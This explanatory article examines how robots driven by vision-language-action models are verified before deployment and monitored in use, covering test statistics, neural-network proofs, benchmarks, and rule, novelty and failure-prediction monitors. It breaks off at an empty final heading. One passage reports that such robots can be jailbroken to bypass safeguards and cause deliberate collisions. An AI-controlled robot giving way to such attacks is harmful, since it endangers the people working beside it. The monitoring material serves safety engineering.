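# Continuous monitoring, digital twins and fallback controllers as alternatives to verifying physical AI before deployment

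## What are physical AI and pre-deployment verification?

Physical AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a robot, a drone or a driverless car. Pre-deployment verification means showing by test, analysis or proof, before the machine is put to use, that it meets its safety requirements. Makers of machinery have long worked this way, getting a design approved once and then selling it. The method is poorly suited to robots with learned behaviour, because they are hard to prove safe in advance and keep changing afterwards through software updates, wear and new surroundings. Engineers and regulators have therefore begun to rely on checks that continue for as long as the robot operates. Whether those checks can replace verification or only add to it is an open question.

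The term "physical AI" is new and loosely defined. *Physical AI* (VerWey, 2026), a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that some companies prefer "embodied AI", and that the main international robotics association does not count drones and driverless cars as robots. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, 2026) offers a more exact definition. A system has physical AI if it can perceive the state of its surroundings, maintain a representation of how things there relate and what its actions will do, and choose and carry out actions, using feedback to correct them. A chatbot that correctly explains how to pick up a glass does not qualify, since it may be unable to estimate the weight of the glass or detect that it is slipping. A city's network of traffic detectors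 and signals might qualify, although it has no body in the usual sense. The same paper points out that physical systems generally lack an easy and exact reset. A developer can restart a simulation from a saved state but cannot undo a chemical spill, and this is much of the reason to verify physical systems before deployment.

Every robot has a controller, the software that turns sensor readings into commands for the motors. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of robots into three generations. Robots of the 1950s to 1970s repeated fixed motions without sensing. Those of the next three decades had cameras and force sensors but reacted by if-then rules. Since the 2010s, robots have increasingly learned from experience. An engineer can read an if-then rule and work out what it will do, but a learned controller's behaviour comes from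 training on data and is encoded in millions or billions of numerical weights. If such a controller slows the robot down near people, there is no written rule for that behaviour that an engineer could inspect.

### One command, from camera to motor

Vision-language-action models (VLAs), the learned controllers that now attract the most attention, turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) describes how developers take a model trained on web images and text and train it further to output robot actions.

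Consider a warehouse robot, invented for illustration but ordinary in its parts. It has a wheeled base with drive motors, a battery, cameras and a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), and on the base sits an arm with six or seven motorised joints. A VLA runs both. The robot drives at up to 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. People work in the same aisles, and the maker sends new software every month. From full speed the base needs

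$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{1.5^2}{2 \times 2} \approx 0.56 \text{ metres}$$

to stop, which takes three quarters of a second.

A worker now tells it to fetch the blue crate from the bottom shelf. At time $t$ the VLA receives three things: the current camera images $I_t$, the instruction $\ell_t$, and the robot's own state $q_t$, such as joint angles and wheel speeds. Kadam and Parsa write these together as the observation $o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t]$ and the controller as a conditional probability

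$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t),$$

the probability of each possible output $A_t$ given that observation.

The output is a "chunk" of $H$ actions, one for the current time step and one for each of the next $H-1$ steps. Each action is a list of numbers that specify, for example, how far to move a joint or how fast to turn a wheel. Conventional motor controllers convert these numbers into electric currents. After the machine moves, its cameras capture a new image and the cycle repeats.

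Two features of this formula matter for safety. First, $\pi$ is a probability, so many VLAs can respond to the same picture and instruction with somewhat different movements each time, and one successful test run does not establish what the robot will do in the next. Second, the observation usually covers only the present moment. Kadam and Parsa note that most VLAs keep no history, partly because long histories take a lot of computation to process. If a person stepped behind a rack a second ago, the current input to such a controller does not show it.

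The chunks exist because large models are slow. Many VLAs compute only a few times a second, while smooth motion takes tens of commands a second. The company Physical Intelligence built its model π0 to send motor commands up to 50 times a second, and Kadam and Parsa report that it needs 73 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card to compute each chunk. *TurboVLA* (2026) describes a faster design that removes the large language model from the middle of the pipeline and runs at 32 cycles a second on a single consumer card. Even so, a robot playing a chunk is acting on an image taken before the chunk began. If the warehouse robot plays 16 actions at 50 a second, the chunk lasts 0.32 seconds, and at top speed the robot travels 0.48 metres in that time. Braking brings the total to about a metre, not counting the distance travelled while the model computes. The robot needs this distance if only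 the VLA detects people, which is one reason engineers seldom want to rely on the VLA alone.

In Kadam and Parsa's comparison, every model whose developers named the hardware ran on a desktop or data-centre graphics card or in the cloud, and several sent their commands to the robot over a network. Verifying a robot controlled this way includes verifying the radio link that carries its commands.

### Verification, validation and certification

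NASA, the American space agency, distinguishes verification from validation in its guidance on systems engineering. Verification shows that a product complies with its requirements, each written as a "shall" statement. Validation shows that the product does what its users need in the place where they will use it. NASA phrases verification as the question "Was the end product realized right?" and validation as "Was the right end product realized?"

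One requirement for the warehouse robot might be that its base shall stop within 0.6 metres from full speed on a dry floor. NASA recognises four methods of verifying such a requirement: test, analysis, inspection and demonstration. A test track and a tape measure would be enough to verify this one, and the robot would pass with four centimetres to spare. Validation checks whether 0.6 metres is a suitable limit in an aisle where people step out from behind a rack at arm's length. If the limit is wrong, a robot can pass every verification test and still fail validation. NASA wants validation tests to take place under realistic or simulated conditions and to judge the product's fitness for typical users.

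The standard definition of certification is "third-party attestation", given in IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), from the former association of accreditation bodies. The IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, defines attestation as a statement, based on a decision after review, that someone has demonstrated the fulfilment of specified requirements. In certification, an outside body issues that statement. If the manufacturer issues it, the proper word is declaration, and the IEC's entry *first-party attestation* advises against the popular term "self-certification" because it blurs the difference. NASA, however, uses "certification" for the audit in which a certifying authority receives the body of evidence on a design. In either sense, someone other than the team that produced the evidence reviews it. The certificate adds no new evidence about the robot, and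 its quality depends on the evidence the reviewer had.

### The classical sequence

The standard process for assessing a machine before approval comes from ISO 12100, the International Organization for Standardization's standard on risk assessment for machines. The draft revision keeps the same order of steps. The designer first sets the machine's limits: its uses, the space it moves in, and its time limits, such as the service life of its parts. For the warehouse robot, this would mean crates up to a certain weight, level aisles and, for example, new brakes after a set number of hours. These limits are close to what roboticists call the operating domain, the places, tasks and conditions for which a machine is approved.

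Hazard identification comes next. ANSI, the American standards institute, describes it as a systematic search for reasonably foreseeable hazards in every phase of the machine's life, from transport and assembly to scrapping, including hazards that appear unexpectedly. The base may run into a picker, and the arm may trap a hand against a shelf or drop a crate. Under ISO's draft, the designer also considers foreseeable misuse, which could include a tired worker riding on the base. The designer then estimates the risk of each hazardous situation from the severity of the possible harm and its probability, which depends among other things on how often people are exposed. Where the risk is too high, the designer reduces it by changing the design if possible, by adding guards and protective devices if not, and by providing warnings and instructions for whatever risk remains. The designer then estimates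 the risk again, because a guard can introduce new hazards.

This work produces the safety requirements. The risk of a collision, for example, leads to a speed limit near people, a stopping distance, and a rule that the base halts when the lidar fails. The manufacturer then has to show that the machine meets these requirements. Tests show what happened in the cases the engineers tried, while a mathematical proof covers every case that fits its assumptions. How much either can show about a learned controller is a difficult question. The next step is conformity assessment, in which the manufacturer or, for some products, an independent body establishes that the machine satisfies the applicable rules. In the European Union, the procedure ends with a declaration of conformity and the CE mark.

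The maker does not repeat the whole verification programme for each copy of a machine before deploying it. NASA similarly verifies a spacecraft design once, however many units it builds, and puts each unit through a smaller set of acceptance tests for workmanship faults. Under this approach, a maker of 200 identical warehouse robots would carry out one full verification and 200 short checks.

### The machine that stays the same

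NASA's rule is that one verification is enough "as long as the design doesn't change". The classical sequence depends on that condition, or a slightly wider version of it. The evidence describes the machine as approved, in the conditions its designers had in mind, so it protects people later only if the machine hasn't changed and is still used in those conditions.

The classical system of machine safety responds to changes in a machine by assessing it again. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery*, a guide to applying ISO 12100, extends risk assessment to machines that are being modified or have had mishaps or malfunctions. In its 2021 proposal for a new machinery law, the European Commission defined a "substantial modification" to include both digital and physical changes. According to Euronorm's *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a trade guide to the law that followed,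 whoever makes such a modification counts as the manufacturer and has to go through the CE process again. Repeating the process is workable for a press that gets a new guard once in ten years, but harder for the warehouse robot, which gets new software twelve times a year.

NVIDIA's GR00T models, a widely used open line of VLAs for humanoid robots, show how much one update can change. Kadam and Parsa report that between versions N1.6 and N1.7, NVIDIA cut the module that generates actions from 32 layers to 16, added 20,000 hours of human video to the training data, and lengthened the action horizon from 16 steps to 40. Only release notes document these changes, so outsiders cannot check them as they could a published paper. If the warehouse robot's action horizon alone changed in this way, a full chunk at 50 actions a second would last 0.8 seconds instead of 0.32, and at top speed the robot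 would travel 1.2 metres on one picture instead of 0.48. An integrator can avoid this by having the robot replan before the chunk runs out, but only if somebody notices the change. Ono writes in *Why governance is the new infrastructure for physical AI* that in physical operations a model change can alter motion paths and safety margins. He is a company founder arguing for better governance and offers no measurements, but the calculation above supports his claim.

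Wear can break the condition without anyone deciding to change the robot. If worn brakes and smooth tyres reduce the robot's braking from 2 to 1.5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance grows from 0.56 to 0.75 metres, and a robot that met the 0.6-metre requirement in January fails it by summer, even though its design is the same. Changes to the warehouse can also break the condition, such as taller racks, crates in shiny film, or a newly opened loading door that lets in low winter sun. These are examples of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained or tested and those in which it now operates. Learned controllers can be sensitive to this shift. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

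### Lifecycle assurance

Aviation dealt with machines that age and change long before robotics did. An aviation authority certifies the design of an aircraft type and also issues a certificate of airworthiness for each aircraft, which stays valid only while the operator maintains the aircraft as the rules require. Airlines and manufacturers report defects found in service. When a defect is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same type, the authority can issue an airworthiness directive that requires every operator to inspect, repair or modify the affected aircraft. Design changes need separate approval. This practice, called continuing airworthiness, supplements type certification and has never replaced it. It deals with designs that change slowly.

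The corresponding idea for physical AI is lifecycle assurance, which means gathering and renewing evidence that a machine is safe for as long as it is in use. Yang and colleagues treat monitoring and adaptation as a separate stage of the life cycle, between deployment and decommissioning. Lifecycle assurance uses several tools, which do rather different jobs.

Some alternatives to pre-deployment verification act on the robot within fractions of a second. A runtime monitor compares what the robot senses and does with set rules or a record of normal behaviour, and raises an alarm when a rule is broken or something looks abnormal. Checking for abnormalities is called anomaly detection. After an alarm, a fallback controller that is simpler and better understood than the VLA takes over and brings the robot to a safe state, one it can stay in without causing harm, such as standing still. Stanford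 Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* also lists slowing down and requesting human assistance as possible responses. Engineers use the term runtime assurance for the combination of unverified controller, monitor, switch and fallback controller.

Other tools work over hours or months. A digital twin is a computer model of one particular machine, updated with that machine's data. The maker of the warehouse robot could test next month's software on the twin of a robot with worn brakes before releasing it. The Shanghai team stresses that a twin has to belong to an identifiable physical counterpart, so a general warehouse simulator would not count. Predictive maintenance uses sensor data to estimate when a part will fail, so that a technician can replace the brakes before the stopping distance grows too long. Fleet monitoring pools the records of all robots of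 the same kind, including near misses, and can reveal a fault too rare to show up on any single robot.

Revalidation means checking again, after a change or a set time, that a machine in use is still safe for its purpose. Stanford Law School calls for regression testing (repeating earlier tests to check whether an update has broken something that used to work), renewed validation and a documented decision after each material change to the model, hardware or surroundings. The results go into the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In the classical sequence, the maker can finish the safety case before the first robot leaves the factory, but when software is updated monthly, the maker has to reopen it every month and decide which of last month's evidence still applies.

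## How much can be proved before deployment?

Critics raise four objections to one-time verification of robots with learned controllers. They say that testing takes too long, mathematical proof covers too little, the robot will meet situations that nobody tested, and the evidence goes out of date. The objections vary in strength, and most apply to only part of the robot.

### Failure-free testing

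The simplest evidence of safety is a long period of operation without a dangerous failure. Suppose that a robot has such failures independently of one another, at a small constant rate of $p$ per hour. The probability that it runs for $n$ hours without one is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

A tester who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than $p$ must make the test long enough that a robot with rate $p$ would get through it by luck only one time in twenty. Setting $e^{-pn} = 0.05$ gives

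$$n = \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

ISO 13849-1, the international standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems, gives reference values for $p$. It grades safety functions, such as an emergency stop, into five Performance Levels from a to e by their average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Level d covers probabilities from one in ten million to one in a million. At that upper limit, the test takes about 3 million hours, or 342 years for one robot running day and night.

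| Highest acceptable rate of dangerous failures | Failure-free hours needed | One robot | 200 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 6 days |
| 1 in 1 million hours (upper limit of level d) | 3 million | 342 years | 1.7 years |
| 1 in 10 million hours (lower limit of level d) | 30 million | 3,420 years | 17 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 1,710 years |

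These totals are best cases because they assume no dangerous failures during the test. If one occurs during a test at the level d limit, the total rises from 3 million to about 4.7 million hours, even if the engineers attribute the failure to chance and change nothing. If they fix the fault, they have a new controller and, strictly, should restart the test.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They concluded that no practical amount of testing could demonstrate the failure rate in the last row of the table, which civil aviation uses for catastrophic failures. They also rejected the shortcut of running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure probabilities, because nobody could show that the programs failed independently.

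Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same statistics to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American traffic caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. They concluded that test driving alone could not show this before the cars went on sale, and they called for other methods of demonstrating safety and for regulation that adapts as evidence comes in.

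The arithmetic is sound, but testing isn't the only way to show that a system is safe. Makers of ordinary safety circuits don't have to run them for 342 years, because ISO 13849-1 lets an engineer calculate the rate of dangerous failures from the known failure rates of relays, sensors and valves, with credit for duplicate channels and self-tests. This method doesn't work for a VLA, because its errors come from what it learned, not from components that break, and nobody has failure rates for individual weights.

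The VLA does not have to meet the target of one failure in a million hours alone. If a separate protective stop catches 99 of every 100 dangerous actions, the VLA may produce one every 10,000 hours, and a fleet of 200 robots could demonstrate that rate in six days. Using the same formula, with $p$ now a probability per trial, the stop would have to handle about 300 staged emergencies without a miss. This calculation is valid only if the stop's misses are unrelated to the VLA's errors, and Butler and Finelli doubted that kind of independence. Still, this approach replaces centuries of testing with shorter tests and an assumption that engineers can examine.

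### What a proof about a neural network establishes

Formal verification of a neural network starts from a property, which consists of a precondition that defines a set of inputs and a postcondition that the output must satisfy for every input in the set. A program called a verifier then proves the property, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time.

A toy example shows how this works. Suppose a very small network sets the warehouse robot's speed $v$ from one input, the distance $d$ in metres to the nearest person:

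$$v = \max(0,\ 2d - 0.5) - \max(0,\ d - 0.5).$$

The verifier must prove that $v$ never exceeds 0.65 metres per second when $d$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. It first bounds each term. The first lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second between 0 and 0.1, so $v$ is at most 0.7. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it combines the largest value of the first term with the smallest value of the second, and no single distance produces both. The verifier therefore splits the range at $d = 0.5$, where the second term switches on. Below that point $v = 2d - 0.5$, which is at most 0.5, and above it $v = d$, which is at most 0.6, so the property holds for every distance in the range.

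The best current tools work in much the same way, by bounding the network's possible outputs and then splitting the problem into cases. But each unit in the network that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so thirty such units can produce more than a billion.

An annual competition tests what the method can prove. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes thirteen tools and 3,618 problems. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million weights, and the winning tool proved all 18 properties set for it. Those properties cover changes to particular photographs, from a single pixel to all 150,528 colour values. Each proof shows only that the network keeps its answer for one picture under the stated changes.

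Results were weaker for transformers, the type of network behind language models and most VLAs. The vision transformer benchmark used two networks of 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, which its proposers had deliberately made shallow and narrow. Each problem allowed every pixel value to change by at most 1/255, and the competition's winner proved 123 of 200 problems within the time limit. One of the robot controllers tested in *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) builds on a model of about 4 billion parameters, some 50,000 times as many as either benchmark network.

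Such a proof may cover only a tiny movement, and the clearest example is a benchmark for indoor robots. Each problem is to determine whether an object classifier keeps its answer when the camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre. The best tools solved 99 of 100 of these problems. The warehouse robot travels that distance in about seven millionths of a second at full speed.

Verification tools also produce wrong results. A lower-ranked tool reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the benchmark's proposers had filtered out most cases with known violations and warn that it may not expose an unsound tool. The same tool gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition. Many verification methods also use exact real numbers, while the robot's computer rounds them, so the result can differ in a borderline case.

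The method works much better when the network is small and its inputs are physical quantities. Three tools solved all 186 problems about networks with 300 neurons and five inputs each, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. For a drone controller with 275 parameters, two tools settled all 80 questions about stability, proving 68 and finding violations in 12. Engineers may therefore be able to prove useful properties of a small controller that takes over from the VLA, even though they cannot do so for the VLA itself.

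### Why "do not hurt anyone" has no formula

Even with faster verifiers, engineers would still have to decide what to prove. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) call this the specification bottleneck in their research agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. A requirement such as "maintain a safe distance" is precise only once someone has specified the context, operating mode, uncertainty and assumptions about the surroundings.

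To prove that a VLA obeys the rule "do not hurt anyone", the precondition would have to define the set of all camera images in which somebody could get hurt. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and nobody has a formula that separates images with a hand behind a crate from images without one. An engineer could train a second network to sort the images, but the proof would then depend on that network being right. The postcondition is at least as hard to define, because the VLA outputs movements of joints and wheels, and whether a movement injures someone depends on the weight of the crate, the firmness of the grip and what the person does next.

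Zheng and colleagues point out that safety requirements concern objects, their positions and how they change over time. They propose that neural networks translate camera images into an explicit description of the scene, with objects, locations and uncertainties, and that conventional software make the safety-critical decisions from that description. An engineer can then write a rule such as "if a person is within one metre, the base moves at no more than 0.3 metres per second" and prove that the software enforces it.

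The proof depends on an accurate description of the scene. The same researchers concede that if perception leaves out a pedestrian, the later reasoning can be formally correct about a scene that does not match the physical world. Testers therefore still have to measure how often perception misses a person, and the failure-free formula applies again. The proof still helps because this question is narrower than whether the whole robot is safe.

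A VLA that goes straight from images to movements has no such intermediate description to check. But the warehouse robot has a lidar, and a rule that the base must brake whenever a reading falls below a set distance is easy to state and verify without reference to the VLA. That rule would prevent many collisions with the base, but it would not stop the arm from dropping a crate on someone's foot, so the specification problem remains for that hazard.

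### Unfamiliar tasks and places

The failure-free formula assumes that conditions in testing resemble those in service. This assumption is least secure when robots with VLAs take on new instructions in new places, which is the ability that makes them attractive. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on detecting failures in VLAs, put the success rate of most leading models at 30 to 60% on real robots with instructions absent from the models' training.

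Scores from 2026 vary widely, but they are nearly perfect on familiar simulated tasks. *TurboVLA* reports 1,952 successes in 2,000 trials on LIBERO, a common set of manipulation benchmarks. Even a perfect score in 2,000 trials would only bound the failure rate at 0.15% per attempt. A robot that failed at that rate while attempting thirty tasks an hour would fail about once every 24 hours of operation.

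Success rates are lower on unfamiliar tasks. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tested π0.5, a successor to π0, and found an average success rate of 59% on tasks it had seen in training and 24% on tasks it had not. Training on a task did not guarantee success either, since the model closed a jar in 87% of attempts but never fitted an object onto a square peg, though it had seen both tasks. In navigation, *Qwen-VLA* (2026) reports success rates of 57.5% and 59.6% on the "unseen" portions of two benchmarks. The first is only 0.6 points above the result of an earlier open model.

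Real robots are slower to test, so the samples are small. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a low-cost benchmark that other laboratories can rebuild, reports that one model tested in a rebuilt set-up succeeded in 8 of 25 trials (32%) under conditions like those in training and 3 of 15 (20%) under different ones. With so few trials, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the low success rate under familiar conditions is more informative.

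Other evidence suggests that the gap can narrow. The model in *Beyond Data Scaling*, which had extra training on robot data, scored 92.5% on short, familiar tasks with a real robot arm. On long tasks outside its training conditions, it scored 82.5%, against 47.5% for a baseline without the extra training. The long-task scores give credit for each completed step, so they are not task completion rates, and the experimenters ran only ten trials per task. Even so, an improvement this large suggests that the 2025 range is not a fixed property of VLAs.

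A controller's robustness depends on the kind of change it faces as well as the size of that change. *Colosseum V2* (2026) separately varied the visual scene, the wording of instructions and the required actions in simulation, and found that generalisation was still limited across all three. Controllers of a different type from π0.5 were almost unaffected by changes in wording but coped worse than π0.5 with visual changes. Testing robustness to one kind of change therefore gives a maker little basis for predicting the effect of another.

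None of these scores measures safety. A robot that fails to pick up a crate may just stand there, which harms nobody, and a robot that succeeds may do so badly. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), which tested older models, classed more than half of the successful runs on two tasks as low quality. The benchmarks do show that a maker cannot state in advance how much of a robot's success under tested conditions will carry over to new ones, which weakens the case for one-time verification.

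Statistics are even less useful against attackers, because a failure rate measured in ordinary use does not show how often a robot will fail when somebody is searching for an input that gets past its safeguards. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a policy paper on the risks of robots with AI, reports that researchers have shown that these robots inherit the "jailbreaking" weaknesses of language models, so a malicious user can bypass their safeguards and cause deliberate collisions.

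### Evidence that goes out of date

Updates, wear and new sites each affect a different part of the evidence. A monthly update most weakens the evidence from failure-free hours, because each new version restarts the count. The 200 warehouse robots together run for about 146,000 hours a month. If none has a dangerous failure, the formula supports only the claim that the rate is below about 20 per million hours, which is twenty times the upper limit of level d. To show within one month that the rate is below that limit, the maker would need more than 4,000 robots.

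Formal proofs are easier to redo after an update than hours of testing are. A proof about a network applies to one exact set of weights, so an update invalidates it, but a computer can attempt a new proof overnight. The competition allowed about six hours for most of its benchmarks. Worn brakes and new sites don't change the weights, so the proof about the network remains valid, but its physical assumptions no longer hold. If an engineer proved that the base always begins to brake in time, assuming a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the proof no longer guarantees this once the brakes deliver only 1.5.

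Zheng and colleagues conclude that certification based only on a pre-deployment snapshot is poorly suited to systems like these. But a change need not invalidate all the earlier evidence, and they don't claim that it does. If each component has a written contract stating what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs, engineers who replace one component need only show that the new one satisfies the same contract. Similarly, a change in the robot's surroundings may invalidate the test data behind one alarm threshold while leaving the robot safe. The objection that systems change is therefore weakest for robots with clearly separated parts and strongest for a single large model that does everything, because every update to that model affects all of its behaviour.

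### Three conclusions people draw

One response is that if no practical test can show an acceptable failure rate, regulators should admit robots on modest evidence and gather the rest in service. Kalra and Paddock's result gives this some support, since a large fleet in service accumulates hours far faster than any test programme.

When safety evidence is gathered after deployment, the people working beside the robots bear the risk in the meantime. If 200 robots complete their first month without a dangerous failure, that record is still compatible, at the 95% level, with a true average of three a month across the fleet. Some verification is still needed before deployment, because operational safeguards also need checking before use. The runtime assurance that Zheng and colleagues recommend, for example, depends on a verified fallback controller.

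Others want to keep approval and add checks once the system is in use. Zheng and colleagues, for example, describe enforcement during operation as a complement to design-time evidence and hold that neither suffices alone. Perlo and colleagues put more weight on approval. They call for mandatory testing and certification of robots with AI, arguing that such machines can cause immediate physical damage and that existing rules leave serious gaps. They also accept that high autonomy and continuous learning are difficult for current safety-testing methods, so it is unclear how much certification could prove.

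The evidence above suggests that a certifier could reasonably demand proof or thorough testing of the brakes, the lidar rule, the protective stop and a small fallback controller, and a measurement of how often perception misses people. For the VLA, the certifier would have to settle for a moderate failure rate under stated conditions. These requirements would be enough to reject a robot whose protective stop misses one emergency in ten, but meeting them would fall far short of showing that a robot is safe.

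A third group would restrict use to what the maker can show to be safe. The warehouse robot could work only in aisles closed to people, or at 0.5 metres per second, where it stops in about 6 centimetres instead of 56. This removes many of the hard questions, because the safety argument no longer depends on the VLA recognising a person. But the buyer loses much of what makes a VLA worth having, because a conventional robot could often replace one that may enter only known aisles and handle only tested crates. Restrictions can loosen as evidence accumulates, and Zheng and colleagues propose that developers expand use in stages, based on what they can specify and check rather than on what the model can do.

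A restriction also has to hold while the robot works. Somebody may prop open the gate to the closed aisle, or load a type of crate that nobody tested. Even the most cautious of the three positions therefore relies on monitoring during operation to detect when the robot has left the conditions that the evidence covers.

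## What can a monitor on the robot detect?

Different runtime monitors can detect that a robot has broken a written rule, that its situation differs from those in its training data, or that its current task is likely to fail. Rule monitors are the most dependable, but they cover only hazards that an engineer can express as a formula. Novelty detectors and failure predictors cover more, but they miss some failures and raise many false alarms. The statistical guarantee that usually comes with them limits only the false alarms.

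### Rule monitors

To build a rule monitor, an engineer writes the rule in a form that a computer can check many times a second. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time, the warehouse robot's speed limit of 0.3 metres per second within a metre of a person becomes

$$\square\,\big(d(t) < 1 \;\rightarrow\; v(t) \le 0.3\big),$$

where $d(t)$ is the distance to the nearest person at time $t$, $v(t)$ is the speed of the base, and the square means "at all times".

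A yes-or-no check would report a violation only after it had happened, so many monitors compute a margin instead. The robot obeys the rule if the person is far enough away or the base is slow enough, so the margin is the larger of two differences:

$$\rho(t) = \max\big(d(t) - 1,\ \ 0.3 - v(t)\big).$$

A positive margin means the rule holds, and a negative one means the robot has broken it. The formula treats one metre and one metre per second as equal, but an engineer could choose a different scale. With a person 2 metres ahead and the base at its full speed of 1.5 metres per second, the margin is 1. At 1.1 metres and the same speed, it is 0.1. If the base is still moving at 0.5 metres per second when the person is 0.8 metres away, the margin is −0.2.

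The base needs 0.54 metres to slow from 1.5 to 0.3 metres per second, so an alarm at a margin of zero comes too late. An alarm at a margin of 0.6 metres leaves just enough room if the person stands still.

Temporal logic can also express deadlines, such as a rule that the base must slow to 0.3 metres per second within 0.7 seconds of a person coming within a metre. The base takes 0.6 seconds to do this with good brakes and 0.8 seconds with the worn brakes described earlier, so the monitor would reveal the wear even though it has no data on the brakes.

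Rule monitors need no training, and they are small enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. Like the proofs described earlier, though, they depend on accurate measurements, which is a particular problem if the monitor and the controller share a sensor that fails to detect something.

A rule for detecting that a task is going wrong is much harder to write. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) found three common patterns in the failed runs of simulated robots: repeating a grasp that doesn't work, freezing, and making large movements that achieve nothing. They turned the size of the movements and the disagreement between successive action chunks into a warning score, and trained a small detector on that score alone. They measured the results by the area under the ROC curve, the probability, in percent, that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher warning score than a randomly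 chosen successful one. A perfect monitor scores 100 and guessing scores 50. On unfamiliar tasks the detector scored 74 with π0-FAST, a variant of π0, but only 30 with π0 itself, which means that it usually gave π0's successful runs higher warning scores than its failed ones. This is probably because π0-FAST tends to fail by swinging the arm about, while π0 tends to fail by repeating the same grasp with steady movements.

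### Novelty detectors

A novelty detector measures how far the robot's current situation is from its training data or from a record of successful runs. In the simplest version, a neural network converts each camera image into a list of numbers that represents a point in space. An engineer stores the points from successful runs. The monitor then computes the distance from the current point to the nearest stored points, and a large distance means the situation is unfamiliar.

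A more compact method uses two networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the engineer trains the second to reproduce the first one's output on observations from successful runs. The outputs then agree on familiar observations and differ on unfamiliar ones, and the size of the difference is the novelty score. Neither method needs examples of failure, which are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect on a real robot.

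Both can raise false alarms, because unfamiliar situations don't always lead to failure. A pure novelty detector raises an alarm even when a VLA handles a new object or instruction well. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) tested one earlier detector of this kind, which raised false alarms in 76% of successful runs.

Their own monitor, FIPER, therefore checks for a second sign, uncertainty about what to do next. It has the controller generate a batch of action chunks for the same observation and measures how scattered they are. It uses entropy because variance would be misleading. A robot that can pass a pillar on either side may produce two very different groups of movements, which gives a high variance even though each group is a sound plan. Entropy stays low when the movements fall into a few tight groups and rises when they spread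 out. FIPER adds up each score over a short period, so that one odd image does not trigger an alarm, and raises an alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds.

Römer and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope and pushing a chair, and deliberately altered some of the scenes. The controllers were not VLAs, since each had learned a single task. The averages show how much depends on the settings:

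| Condition for an alarm | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs, stricter threshold | 72% | 16% | 47% of maximum run length |
| Both signs, looser threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either sign, stricter threshold | 98% | 82% | 8% |
| Either sign, looser threshold | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The monitor in the last row catches every failure, but it is useless because it raises an alarm almost immediately in almost every run. With the looser threshold and both signs required, the percentage of failures caught and the percentage of successful runs left without an alarm average 78%, which is better than any of the four earlier methods in the comparison.

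### Failure predictors

A failure predictor learns from runs that people have labelled as successes or failures. *SAFE* trains one on the VLA's internal features, the numbers in its last layer just before it converts them into movements. The idea is that these features differ between runs that are going well and runs that are not, in a similar way across tasks.

To build the predictor, the researchers run the VLA on several tasks, save its features $e_t$ at every time step, and record only whether each run succeeded. They then train a small network $g$, just two layers deep, whose output a function $\sigma$ squeezes to a value between 0 and 1. The failure score at time $t$ is the sum of these values so far:

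$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big).$$

Training pushes this score up in failed runs and down in successful ones. In use, the monitor raises an alarm when $s_t$ exceeds a threshold $\delta_t$ that changes during the run. A second version replaces the sum with a small network with memory. Both versions add less than a millisecond to the VLA's computing time.

The researchers tested both versions on tasks left out of training. In simulation, the area under the ROC curve averaged 78 for the version with the sum and 77 for the one with a memory, compared with 74 for the best competing method, which was based on distances between features. One simulator ends a run as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed runs always last longest, and a monitor that only counted seconds would have scored perfectly. The researchers therefore cut all runs of a task to the same length.

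The results were weaker on a real robot arm with 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth. The better version scored 87 on the tasks it had trained on but only 64 on the three left out. A score of 64 is halfway between chance and the result in simulation. The researchers suggest that failures on the real tasks had less in common because the tasks were more varied.

The training labels also limit what such a monitor can detect. *SAFE* counts a run as failed only if the robot did not complete its task. If the warehouse robot delivers the right crate but clips a picker's elbow on the way, the run counts as a success, and the network would learn to give it a low failure score. A failure predictor therefore can't replace the speed-and-distance rule.

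### What the threshold guarantees

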